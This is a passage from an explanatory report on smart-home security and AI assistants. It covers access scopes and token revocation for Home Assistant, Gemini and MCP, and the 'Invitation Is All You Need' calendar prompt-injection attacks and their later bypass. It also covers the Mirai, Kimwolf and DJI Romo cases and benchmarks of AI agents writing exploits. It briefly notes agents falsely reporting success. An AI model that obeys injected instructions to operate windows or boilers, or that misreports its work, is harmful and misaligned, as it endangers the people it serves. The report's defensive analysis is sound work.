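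The main address also has a read-only option, which leaves out every tool that could change something. This option depends on labels that programmers attach to their tools. Home Assistant's developer documentation treats an unlabelled tool as one that can change or delete things, so a forgotten label is harmless, but the option would include a tool wrongly labelled as read-only.

Owners can also grant access to a fixed sequence of actions. According to Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents*, each script the owner exposes becomes a tool. A "movie night" script that dims the lamp and closes the blinds would let a model do both together without giving it separate control of the blinds.

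According to Google, connecting the Gemini app to Google Home gives Gemini access to all the homes and devices that the user's account can access, including any that the user adds later or that other people share. But Gemini can't unlock a door, complete a security action that needs a PIN, or add or delete devices. Google also warns users not to rely on Gemini where a device's failure to start or stop could hurt someone.

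Once one member of a household switches to Gemini for Home, the version for smart speakers and displays, everyone in the home can use it, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Household managers can restrict searches of camera history to people whose voices the system recognises.

| Connection | Devices covered | Devices added later | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
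| Home Assistant, Device control address | Those the owner exposes | Only after the owner exposes them | No administrative tasks |
| Home Assistant, main address with default settings | All | Included | Needs an administrator's login |
| Gemini app with Google Home | All those the account can access | Included | No unlocking doors, no actions that need a PIN |

### Scopes and revocation

A token can carry *scopes*, named permissions such as `files:read`. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program should hold only the permissions its task needs.

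Suppose a hub had one scope for lights and another for locks, and Claude held a token for the lights. If Claude tried to unlock the front door, an MCP server following the July 2026 rules would return status 403 and the missing scope. Claude's software could then send the owner back to the login page to approve that scope, and retry with a new token. This *step-up* lets an assistant start with very little access and ask for more when a task requires it.

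However, permissions tend to accumulate. When the software requests the new token, it is supposed to include the old scopes so that the assistant doesn't lose access it still needs. An assistant that once unlocked the door for a delivery may therefore keep that ability. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the software asks for every scope the server lists. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this because a general-purpose program rarely knows enough about a particular service to choose. It also warns that a thief who steals a token with broad scopes gains access to unrelated tools, and that users may decline a request that lists too many permissions.

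MCP also requires each server to accept only tokens issued for that server. If the owner connects Claude to a malicious weather service, the service can't use the token it receives to operate the lamp. But authorisation is optional in MCP, and a server without it accepts requests from anyone who can reach it.

A Gemini user can take access away by disconnecting Google Home in the app's settings, and a Home Assistant user can do so by deleting the MCP integration, which cuts off every AI app that uses it. Waiting for a token to expire may not be enough, because many services also issue a *refresh token*, which lets software obtain new access tokens without another login. An owner may put off revoking a broad token because everything that depends on it would stop working at once.

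### Agents with a shell

A coding agent on the owner's laptop doesn't need anyone to approve a list of scopes. Without a sandbox, it can use the owner's SSH keys, tokens saved by command-line tools, and passwords left in configuration files. If it can operate the owner's browser, it can also act on any website where the owner is still logged in.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges messages directly with the AI app isn't supposed to follow the protocol's login procedure. Instead, it takes its credentials from its environment, meaning whatever the user or the system has made available to programs there. MCP's security guidance notes that such servers run with the same privileges as the app that starts them, and it recommends warning users about commands that touch the home folder or SSH keys.

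Suppose the owner once wrote a small program that turns on the lamp at sunset, and saved an administrator's token for Home Assistant in the program's settings file. If an agent on the laptop reads that file, it can use the token to send commands directly to Home Assistant. The list of exposed devices doesn't apply, because the agent isn't using the tools meant for assistants. Home Assistant would record the commands under the owner's account.

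The owner also has no single connection to cancel. Stopping the agent ends its access, but if it has copied a key elsewhere, the owner must replace that key on every machine that accepts it. Running the agent under a separate user account, or in a sandbox that hides the home folder, avoids much of this problem. Many developers still give their agents full access because work such as publishing code or repairing a server requires credentials.

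### The confused deputy

An assistant with valid credentials can also do harm on behalf of someone who has none. Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, described the problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, based on events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. Customers could also name a file in which the compiler should save debugging information. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

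Hardy argues that the code for saving debugging information was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the engineers added the new permission. The compiler now had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to specify which one to use. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files. The engineers tried adding a command to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

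Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

*Prompt injection* creates a similar problem for AI assistants. An attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Like the Tymshare customer, the attacker supplies only text, and the assistant acts on it with its own authority, which in this case comes from the owner's token.

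Capabilities are harder to apply to a language model than to a compiler. A compiler handles file names separately from the rest of its work, so a programmer can replace them with capabilities. A language model receives the owner's request and the attacker's email as one stretch of text, and it can mistake one for the other. The software around the model can still apply Hardy's idea by withholding the home controls while the model reads email. The model then has no tool for opening a window, even if it tries to follow a hidden instruction to do so.

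### Calendar invitations that opened windows

In the best-known demonstration on home devices, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked three of Google's assistants: Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones, and Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts and devices. The attacker needed the victim's email address and an ordinary computer.

In the home-control attacks, the researchers sent the user a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events. After the user's next ordinary reply, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. Google had a rule to stop Gemini's calendar component from starting its home component directly, but the calendar's text still reached the central model, which was allowed to start either component.

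The paper covers 14 scenarios, including deleting appointments, stealing emails and starting a video call that showed the user to the attacker. It relies on someone else's earlier demonstration for the spread of disinformation, and it describes a self-spreading email worm as something an attacker could build.

Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario with a method adapted from a car-security standard. They scored the possible harm to the user's safety, privacy, finances and daily life, and took the worst score as the impact. They then combined this with a likelihood score and estimated how far a set of defences would lower the risk:

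| Outcome | Risk without defences | Risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Critical | Medium |
| Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing emails | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | High | Low |
| Turning the lights on or off | High | Low |
| Deleting calendar events | Medium | Very low |

The windows received the top rating mainly because someone could photograph the user through them. Burglary was rated one step less severe.

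The paper reports that 73% of the threats were high to critical, although the ten it lists out of 14 make 71%. More importantly, "likelihood" here is the average of six scores for how easy an attack is to mount, including the equipment, skill and time it takes, so it doesn't measure how often the attack works.

The estimates for the defences are also sensitive to small changes in scoring. The researchers assumed that, with the defences in place, an attacker would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge and months of preparation. The six scores then average 1.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, just under the cutoff of 1.2 for "unlikely". Raising any one of them by a point would move the attack into the next category and make the risk from the windows high again.

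Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on video. As new defences, it said Gemini would ask for confirmation before more of its sensitive actions, handle links more strictly, and use *classifiers*, separate models trained to recognise malicious instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) adds that Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of such attacks and surrounded outside text with reminders to keep to the user's task.

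### Later tests of the defences

By August 2025, researchers at the security company SafeBreach, where Yair works, had found a way around these defences using ordinary message notifications on Android phones. SafeBreach (2026) reports reproducing almost all the outcomes that Google was thought to have fixed, including control of windows, boilers and lights. Google fixed the new flaw in mid-November, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the fix improved the classifiers on Google's servers and that the researchers found no sign that criminals had used the attack.

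Google's defences were not identical to the set that Nassi and colleagues had rated, so the bypass does not directly refute their estimate. But it suggests that an attack may not require months of preparation and a cluster of graphics processors, at least for people who already know the system well.

*Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (Gülen, 2026) describes another calendar invitation attack, from January 2026. The company Miggo Security used an invitation to make Gemini leak details of a user's meetings, but the attack did not operate any devices.

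By April, Google was describing prompt injection as "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, separates the company's fixed rules, such as confirmation prompts and limits on chaining tools together, from its AI-based defences. Google retrains its classifiers on variations of each newly discovered attack and has made Gemini better at ignoring hidden instructions. The fixed rules seem more dependable for home devices, because a classifier has to recognise malicious text that an attacker can keep rewording. A rule requiring a PIN to unlock any door applies regardless of the wording.

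Other companies' agents have the same problem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites tests in which 50 to 80% of attacks succeeded against coding agents such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Those tests used earlier models, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. *Beyond Instruction Override* (November 2026) found that defences still left some forms of influence unaddressed. That study ran in simulated environments and did not attack any agent in public use.

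### Broad or narrow access

One reason to give an assistant broad access is that people expect it to handle new devices. Someone who says "turn everything off, I'm leaving" expects that to include the heater that arrived last week. If every new device needs separate approval, the assistant will often fail at such requests. An agent may also find partway through a long task that it needs another permission while its user is asleep. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, gives this as a reason for the protocol's rules on step-up and refresh tokens. And as with Chrome's local-network prompt, an owner who is repeatedly asked to approve the lamp may start choosing "always allow", perhaps for the lock as well.

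Narrow access limits the damage from an attacker, a stolen token or a model that misunderstands its user. It helps even when nobody foresaw the particular attack. It can also make the assistant work better. Home Assistant advises owners to expose as few devices as possible, citing speed and the cost of sending a long device list to the model with every request.

Nassi and colleagues recommend minimal permissions but don't think users' choices should be the main defence, since most people are not security experts. They would rather companies made the full set of functions safe to use. The SafeBreach bypass is a reason not to wait for that, because for some months an owner who had never connected the windows was better protected than one who relied on Google's filters.

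How much access an assistant should have depends on the device and on what else the assistant reads. A deceived assistant can do little harm with a lamp, and confirming every use would take longer than using the wall switch. A lock, a window or a boiler justifies a confirmation each time, preferably enforced by software that the model can't override. The riskiest setup is an assistant that reads messages from strangers and can operate such devices without asking. The lamp's owner could avoid this by connecting Claude to the Device control address with only the lights exposed, and operating the lock only from the phone app.

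## Which devices obey strangers anyway?

A device may obey a stranger because a check that should have blocked the command is weak or missing. The fault can be in the device, on the manufacturer's servers, or in another machine in the same house. Attackers and one vacuum owner have found faults in all three places.

### Mirai and the factory passwords

In late 2016, attackers used hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers to flood websites with traffic without the device owners' knowledge. Malware called Mirai had turned the devices into a *botnet*, a group of hijacked machines that carry out one operator's instructions. The floods were *distributed denial-of-service* (DDoS) attacks, in which so many machines send traffic at once that the target can't answer its real visitors. The targets included the security journalist Brian Krebs's website and Dyn, a company that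 provides DNS.

Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed how it spread, using its published source code and the probes that infected devices sent to a monitored block of 4.7 million addresses:

1. An infected device sent packets to random IPv4 addresses, looking for Telnet, an old protocol for logging in to a machine remotely.
2. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords, chosen at random from a built-in list of 62.
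3. If a pair worked, Mirai sent the address and the login to a server that the attackers ran.
4. A separate program logged in, identified the type of system, and installed a matching version of Mirai.
5. The new victim started its own search and waited for instructions to attack.

The devices met all four conditions for control. They were reachable from the internet, they ran a Telnet service that accepted connections, a factory password gave the authority to log in, and Telnet opened a shell that could run any program.

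These devices required a password, but manufacturers had given many units the same one and owners had not changed it. Mirai's list included 123456 for one brand of camera and 00000000 for a printer. A limit on guessing would have slowed Mirai only a little. At ten guesses an hour, the rate in the earlier table of keys and PINs, an attacker could try all 62 pairs in just over six hours.

Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000. It peaked at 600,000 in late November 2016, but default passwords do not explain all of that peak. Antonakakis and colleagues trace the jump to a new version that exploited a flaw in the remote-management service of some home routers. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon afterwards, and by the end of February 2017 the number of infected devices had fallen to about 100,000.

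Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so the next probe could infect the device again. Mirai's source code became public in September 2016, and rival operators soon produced dozens of variants. People still build on it, and *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a descendant that appeared this August.

### One vacuum's token and 7,000 vacuums

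In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code to work out how DJI's app communicates with the company's servers, then built his own app to do the same. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

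Like the lamp in the running example, a Romo keeps a connection open to its manufacturer. It uses MQTT, a protocol in which devices send messages to a central server called a *broker*. Each message is labeled with a *topic*, and the broker forwards it to every program subscribed to that topic. A program can also use a wildcard to subscribe to every topic at once. DroneXL (2026) explains that DJI's broker had no rules about who could subscribe to what, so any customer who used the wildcard received messages from everyone's devices.

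Azdoufal had extracted the token from his own vacuum, and DJI's servers correctly accepted it as genuine, a step called authentication. They then skipped authorisation, which would have meant checking whether each vacuum he asked about belonged to his account. The lamp's manufacturer makes this check before it passes on an instruction.

DJI pointed out that the vacuums' traffic had always been encrypted. Encryption kept eavesdroppers from reading messages between a vacuum and the broker, but the broker treated Azdoufal as a legitimate subscriber and sent him those messages.

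His control over the devices is less certain than the headlines suggest. Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a copy of The Verge's original report, describes a live demonstration in which his laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices in nine minutes. Using only the serial number of a vacuum that a Verge journalist had been reviewing, he saw that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home. He could not drive that vacuum or look through its camera, because DJI had already blocked those functions. The main evidence that he could previously do both is his own account of an earlier test with a friend. DJI called unauthorised access to live video a "theoretical potential" and said actual occurrences were "extremely rare", without saying there had been none. It linked nearly all the activity it found to researchers testing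 their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions".

### What the AI contributed

Claude Code helped Azdoufal understand an undocumented protocol and write software that used it. By his account, he did not crack or guess anything to get in. The check was already missing, and an ordinary customer would not have noticed because DJI's own app presumably requested access only to that customer's vacuum.

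Flaws like this used to be harder to find and exploit, because writing a replacement for the app took specialist skill or a lot of patience. Lichtenberg argues that AI coding tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge. The Romo case supports the claim that the tools make it easier, but Azdoufal works in technology, so the case doesn't show how much they help people who know less. He also found the flaw by accident, so the case is poor evidence of how well an AI would do if someone told it to look for one.

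### The repair

DJI fixed the flaw on its servers, so owners did not have to do anything. It installed a first patch on February 8 but missed some servers, and it patched the rest on February 10. About half an hour before the demonstration, a spokesperson had told The Verge that the issue was resolved. By the next morning, Azdoufal's program could not detect any vacuums, including his own.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company's staff found the problem in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. Azdoufal doubts this. He had also found a way to view his own vacuum's camera without its security PIN, a flaw that DJI fixed by late February. According to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026), the company paid $30,000 for one of the discoveries.

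Central servers made it possible to repair thousands of vacuums in a few days, but had also exposed them all at once. A lawyer at Baker McKenzie suggests that criminals with this kind of access could threaten to turn off customers' thermostats in winter unless the manufacturer paid a ransom.

### Kimwolf and the relay in the living room

The Kimwolf botnet infected devices behind home routers by going through other devices in the same homes (Krebs on Security, January 2, 2026).

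It depended on *residential proxies*. Companies sell the use of home internet connections to customers who want their traffic to look as if it comes from an ordinary household. Software on a phone or TV box in the home relays the traffic. That software often arrives inside a free app or comes installed on a cheap TV box, and many owners don't know it is there. In outline, the attack worked like this:

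1. The relaying device opened a connection to the proxy company. The router allowed it, as it allows the lamp's connection to its manufacturer.
2. The attackers used the proxy service to send a request through that device.
3. The company refused requests for private addresses such as 192.168.1.40, so the attackers gave a domain name instead. Its DNS record pointed to a private address, and the company's filter missed this.
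4. The relaying device sent the request from inside the home, either to another device there or to itself.
5. If the target accepted commands without a login, the attackers installed Kimwolf.

The last step usually worked because of Android Debug Bridge, a tool that lets engineers configure and test Android devices. Manufacturers should switch it off before they sell a product. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security company Synthient, bought several of the TV box models most common in the botnet and found that nearly all of them had the tool switched on and gave administrator rights to anyone who connected.

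The proxy company should have checked the address that the name resolved to, as Chrome now does when a web page contacts a local device. The TV box should have required proof of identity instead of accepting any sender that could reach it.

Until the proxy companies fixed their filters, anyone with an account could have bought a route that let a program in a data centre reach the lamp at 192.168.1.40, provided the home contained a relay. A command to switch off would probably have worked on the original HTTP lamp, which had no password, but the Matter lamp would have rejected it because the sender had no certificate for the home.

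The relay doesn't have to belong to the household. Krebs on Security gives the example of a guest whose phone contains a proxy app. Attackers may go through the phone to infect a digital photo frame and a TV box, which stay infected after the guest leaves.

### Kimwolf's size and the attempts to stop it

Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* estimates that Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, with large numbers in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. The Chinese security company XLab estimated 1.8 to 2 million. US prosecutors say more than one million, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation*. Infected devices are hard to count because home internet addresses change. Synthient saw about 12 million Kimwolf addresses a week, roughly six for every device it thought was infected.

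Synthient warned 11 proxy companies on December 17, 2025. IPIDEA, a Chinese company whose network was the main route for the infections, fixed the vulnerability on December 28 and blamed an old testing module that lacked the company's restrictions. After an earlier takedown of the botnet's control servers, Brundage had seen it recover from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days through IPIDEA alone.

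On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets. Together, the four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. In May, Canadian police arrested a man accused of running Kimwolf (Krebs on Security, *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster 'Dort' Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada*, 2026).

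By then others had copied the method. Krebs on Security reported in March that several newer botnets were competing for the same vulnerable devices. Kimwolf's developers had also prepared for more takedowns. Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7*, published in August, analyses a version discovered in February. This version finds its control servers through records on the Ethereum blockchain, which are harder to seize than ordinary domain names, and switches to the anonymity network Tor if that fails.

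Fixing the security flaw in a proxy service removes one way to reach the TV boxes, but they still accept commands from anyone who finds another way.

### How common are weak devices?

Most of the recent figures come from people tracking a particular attack, so they are better evidence about cheap TV boxes than about household devices in general.

Synthient found that 67% of the Android devices in IPIDEA's proxy network accepted commands without authentication. It found about six million vulnerable addresses, though the number of devices may be much lower. The 67% does not apply to Android devices in general, because proxy networks contain an unusually large share of TV boxes that came with relay software.

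Workplaces have these devices too. Infoblox, which sells network security services, found that nearly 25% of its cloud customers had made DNS queries for Kimwolf's domains. This suggests that each of these customers had a relaying device on its network, but not that Kimwolf had infected anything there. In June, Krebs on Security reported on another botnet, Popa, which had used millions of TV boxes to relay traffic over four years.

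Hijacked devices still seem to be a small minority. The Justice Department counted hundreds of thousands in the United States across the four botnets. About 54 million US households had at least one smart-home device in 2020, according to a market estimate that Lichtenberg cites. Even if the botnets held a million American devices, there would be fewer than one for every 50 of those households. The comparison is rough and leaves out vulnerable devices that nobody has attacked yet.

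It is harder to estimate how many devices are unpatched, because outsiders often can't tell a device's model or software version. Antonakakis and colleagues could identify the type, model or maker from only 31.5% of the replies they studied from infected devices. The IPv6 scan described earlier found tens of thousands of reachable printers but did not test whether they would accept a stranger's commands.

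### What the law now requires

Since April 29, 2024, the UK has banned universal default passwords under its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. Each new consumer device must have its own password or let the user choose one, and manufacturers can't number the passwords in sequence. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates, though the law sets no minimum period. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

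The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law on December 10, 2024, is much broader but not yet fully in effect. From September 11, 2026, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about them. The main requirements apply from December 11, 2027, when products will need secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and, in most cases, security updates for at least five years. Until then, wireless devices that connect to the internet must meet a narrower set of EU security rules for radio equipment, which took effect on August 1, 2025.

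The two laws would deal with the faults in these cases differently:

| Fault | UK law | EU Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The same factory password on every unit (Mirai) | Banned | Conflicts with the duty to provide secure default settings |
| A server that doesn't check who owns a device (DJI) | No requirement | Covered if the device needs the server for one of its functions |
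| A service that asks for no password (Kimwolf) | Probably not covered, since the rule concerns passwords | Conflicts with the duty to prevent unauthorised access |
| A device sold before the rules took effect | Not covered | Exempt from the main requirements unless someone substantially modifies it |

Meeting a standard does not guarantee that every check works. DJI says the Romo is certified to the European standard for consumer devices, ETSI EN 303 645, and to EN 18031, the standard written for the EU's radio-equipment rules. The company doesn't say whether the vacuum already had these certificates while the flaw existed. Either way, an assessment focused on the vacuum could easily miss a fault in the permissions on DJI's servers.

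Older devices are the largest gap. A camera sold in 2016 with a password from Mirai's list can legally stay plugged in for as long as it works. The EU's reporting duty covers products already on the market, but it doesn't require manufacturers to repair the flaws they report.

Unbranded TV boxes are hard to regulate even when they are new. They sell for $40 to $400 under constantly changing names, often through large online shops, and some come with malware already installed. Both laws also place duties on importers and sellers, but officials have to find the company responsible before they can fine it.

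Synthient advises owners to wipe or destroy infected TV boxes. Someone who wants to keep an old camera can change its password, if the software allows it, then restart the camera and move it to its own VLAN. Firewall rules should also block other devices in the home from connecting to the camera, since an attacker could use any of them as a relay.

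## What lies between knowing a flaw and using it?

Mirai's operators needed only a list of passwords, but most flaws take much more work to use. A published report may explain that a camera's software mishandles overlong messages, but a reader still needs an *exploit*, a working input or program that makes use of the flaw. Writing one can take an expert weeks. In 2025 most AI agents failed at this step. By late 2026 the strongest ones often succeeded, though much less often when the target's normal protections were on.

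### Six stages of an attack

Suppose an agent on a rented server has the report about the camera, and its task is to get into a laptop in the same house. It would usually go through these stages:

1. Identify the software. Most flaws affect only certain versions. Two cameras with the same name on the box may contain different chips and firmware, and the owner may have installed an update last week. Published material lists the vulnerable versions, but only the camera itself can reveal which one it runs, and many devices don't report it.
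2. Reach the flaw. The agent's message has to arrive at the piece of code that contains the mistake. The router may block it, or the code may run only after someone logs in or turns on an optional feature. That depends on the owner's settings, which no manual records.
3. Build the exploit. The message has to make the camera do something useful for the attacker instead of just crashing it. Some of the camera's protections may depend on random numbers that it picks each time it starts.
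4. Gain a *foothold*, a first machine or account inside the network from which the attacker can go on. One command on the camera achieves little if the connection then closes. The agent has to find out by trying which outgoing traffic the router allows and whether a restart wipes its work.
5. Raise privileges. The hijacked program may have few rights. Getting more takes another flaw, or a password that somebody left on the device, and the agent has to look around inside to find either.
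6. Move on to other machines, which security specialists call *lateral movement*. The agent looks for the laptop and for credentials that it accepts, then starts again at the first stage. From outside, it had no way to tell whether the laptop was even switched on.

Attackers can often skip a stage. A stolen password makes an exploit unnecessary, and a cheap camera may have no further privileges to gain.

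*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the stages fitted together in the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The attackers broke into two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. On one of them they found unencrypted passwords, which nobody could have deduced from outside were there. They used the passwords to get into the company's database servers and copied data from 48 databases.

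An attacker who practises on a copy needs less contact with the target itself. Anyone can buy the same model of camera as the target, take it apart and crash it repeatedly. This shows how the model behaves, but not how a particular owner has set it up. An attacker cannot buy a copy of a company's internal network.

### Why a crash is not yet control

Many serious flaws are errors in how a program uses memory. A program might set aside space for 100 characters but, because of a missing check, accept 150. The extra 50 overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, and the program usually crashes. To take control, an attacker has to replace that neighboring data with exactly the right values, which requires knowing where things are stored in memory.

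Modern systems make a known flaw harder to use. With *address space layout randomisation* (ASLR), the operating system loads the parts of a program at random positions in memory each time it starts. An attacker can't work out these positions by reasoning alone, but a second flaw may leak them. A *stack canary* is a secret number placed next to sensitive data, and the program stops if it finds that the number has changed. Many programs also run in a sandbox, which limits what they can access.

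Attackers may need to combine several flaws to take control of a machine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected organisations in April 2026, combined two to four flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One flaw might reveal where something was in memory and another might allow it to be changed. Together, the flaws gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The model also found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans of the code.

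The kernel is also hard to exploit for other reasons. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains that other programs keep changing the layout of kernel memory, and that many kernel flaws depend on timing the attacker can't fully control. A different version or configuration may need a different exploit, and a crash reveals little about what went wrong.

Trying to exploit a flaw can also show that a target is weaker than it looks. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, that let a stranger take over any machine running a certain file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have dismissed the flaw from reading the source code alone, because stack canaries normally block that kind of attack. Only the attempt to exploit it revealed that this piece of code had no canary.

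### The arithmetic of long attacks

A long attack has to go right many times in a row. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, count 32 steps in The Last Ones, a test network from the UK AI Security Institute. If each step works with probability p, and the steps are independent, the whole attack works with probability p^32:

| Reliability of each step | Whole attack, one try per step | Whole attack, one retry per step |
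|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

If each try works 95% of the time, a step with one retry fails only when both tries fail, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Each step then works 99.75% of the time, and all 32 work 92% of the time. One retry therefore helps more than cutting the error rate from 5% to 1%.

The agent has to notice a failure before it can retry. If it notices only half of its failures, the 92% drops to 43%. This is one reason the false reports of success described earlier can ruin a long attack as well as an honest task.

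An agent can also learn from an error message what to change. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in three hacking contests, and it finished 25th of 368 active teams in the hardest. It sometimes produced a wrong solution but corrected it in one attempt after seeing the error message. The researchers still judged that AI systems needed human guidance to combine individual exploits into a whole operation.

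A failed exploit may crash the target service or alert its owner. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that an attacker may get only one attempt, so exploits that people buy and sell need to be stable. For one flaw whose publicly known exploits depended on luck, Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time.

The steps of an attack are not independent either, which can make the table's estimates far too low or too high. If an agent completes every step in 95 networks out of 100 and fails every step in the other five, each step works 95% of the time, but so does the whole attack, and retrying a failed step doesn't help. One administrator's password may give access to ten machines at once, while a wrong guess about a software version can make every step that depends on it fail.

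### Incalmo's higher-level tools

Singer and colleagues tested the whole sequence in 2025 on 40 simulated company networks with 22 to 50 machines each. An attack counted as successful if it captured at least one important file or machine. The best existing system, Claude Sonnet 4 with an expert's prompt and a command line, succeeded in 3 of the 40.

The logs from ten of the networks show why. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90% of what this system did was irrelevant, such as guessing passwords or attacking services that had no usable flaw. It also used the wrong commands for 6 to 41% of the relevant tasks. One failed exploit could keep it from finding any of the weaknesses that were reachable only through that exploit. The models' context windows also filled up, and in one run a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

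Singer and colleagues then built Incalmo, which gives the model five high-level tasks to choose from: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, raise privileges, and copy data out. Conventional programs, written with expert knowledge and supplied with a library of known exploits, carry out each task. A separate database records what the attack has found. With the same model, this system succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

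The models had trouble planning as well as acting. Most of the commands they chose were irrelevant, and Incalmo's short menu removed most of the bad choices. When the researchers let language models carry out the high-level tasks in place of the conventional programs, the results were poor. The networks were also undefended and contained only known kinds of weakness.

### Two Firefox exploits, then 181

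In early 2026, AI could find flaws much more easily than it could exploit them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Anthropic then had the model try to exploit the flaws it had found. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits that worked, but only in Anthropic's test environment, and the company called them "crude".

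Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and published the result in April. The new model produced 181 working exploits in 250 trials. In another 29, it gained control of the processor's registers, an important step towards running its own code. Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train it for this, and attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

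Almost all of the 181 Firefox exploits relied on the same two flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would have needed a further flaw to take over a user's computer. Even so, the same company's models went from almost never completing this stage to usually completing it.

### The ladder from crash to control

Two larger tests followed in May. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, chose 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and left its usual protections on. The agents received the source code and the patch that fixed each flaw. Each had three runs of 300 turns, and a turn usually meant one tool call. The researchers split exploitation into 16 capabilities on five levels and checked each one automatically. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws took a model to each level:

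| Model | Ran the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained abilities inside V8's sandbox | Got beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models reached the flawed code easily because the patch showed where it was. They differed most at the sandbox. Even Mythos Preview spent most of its effort on the later steps. In successful runs, it could read and write memory inside the sandbox by about turn 60 but needed 110 to 200 turns to finish. On a typical flaw that it could exploit, two of its three runs succeeded. GPT-5.5 ran its own code by exploiting one flaw when it used Codex instead of the researchers' harness.

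Wang and colleagues tested 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. With the main protections switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. The researchers then switched standard protections on and retested each model only on the flaws it had exploited. Mythos Preview still exploited 45 and GPT-5.5 exploited 21, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 15 to none. Decades-old defences stopped most of the exploits, but the strongest models got around them in a substantial minority of cases.

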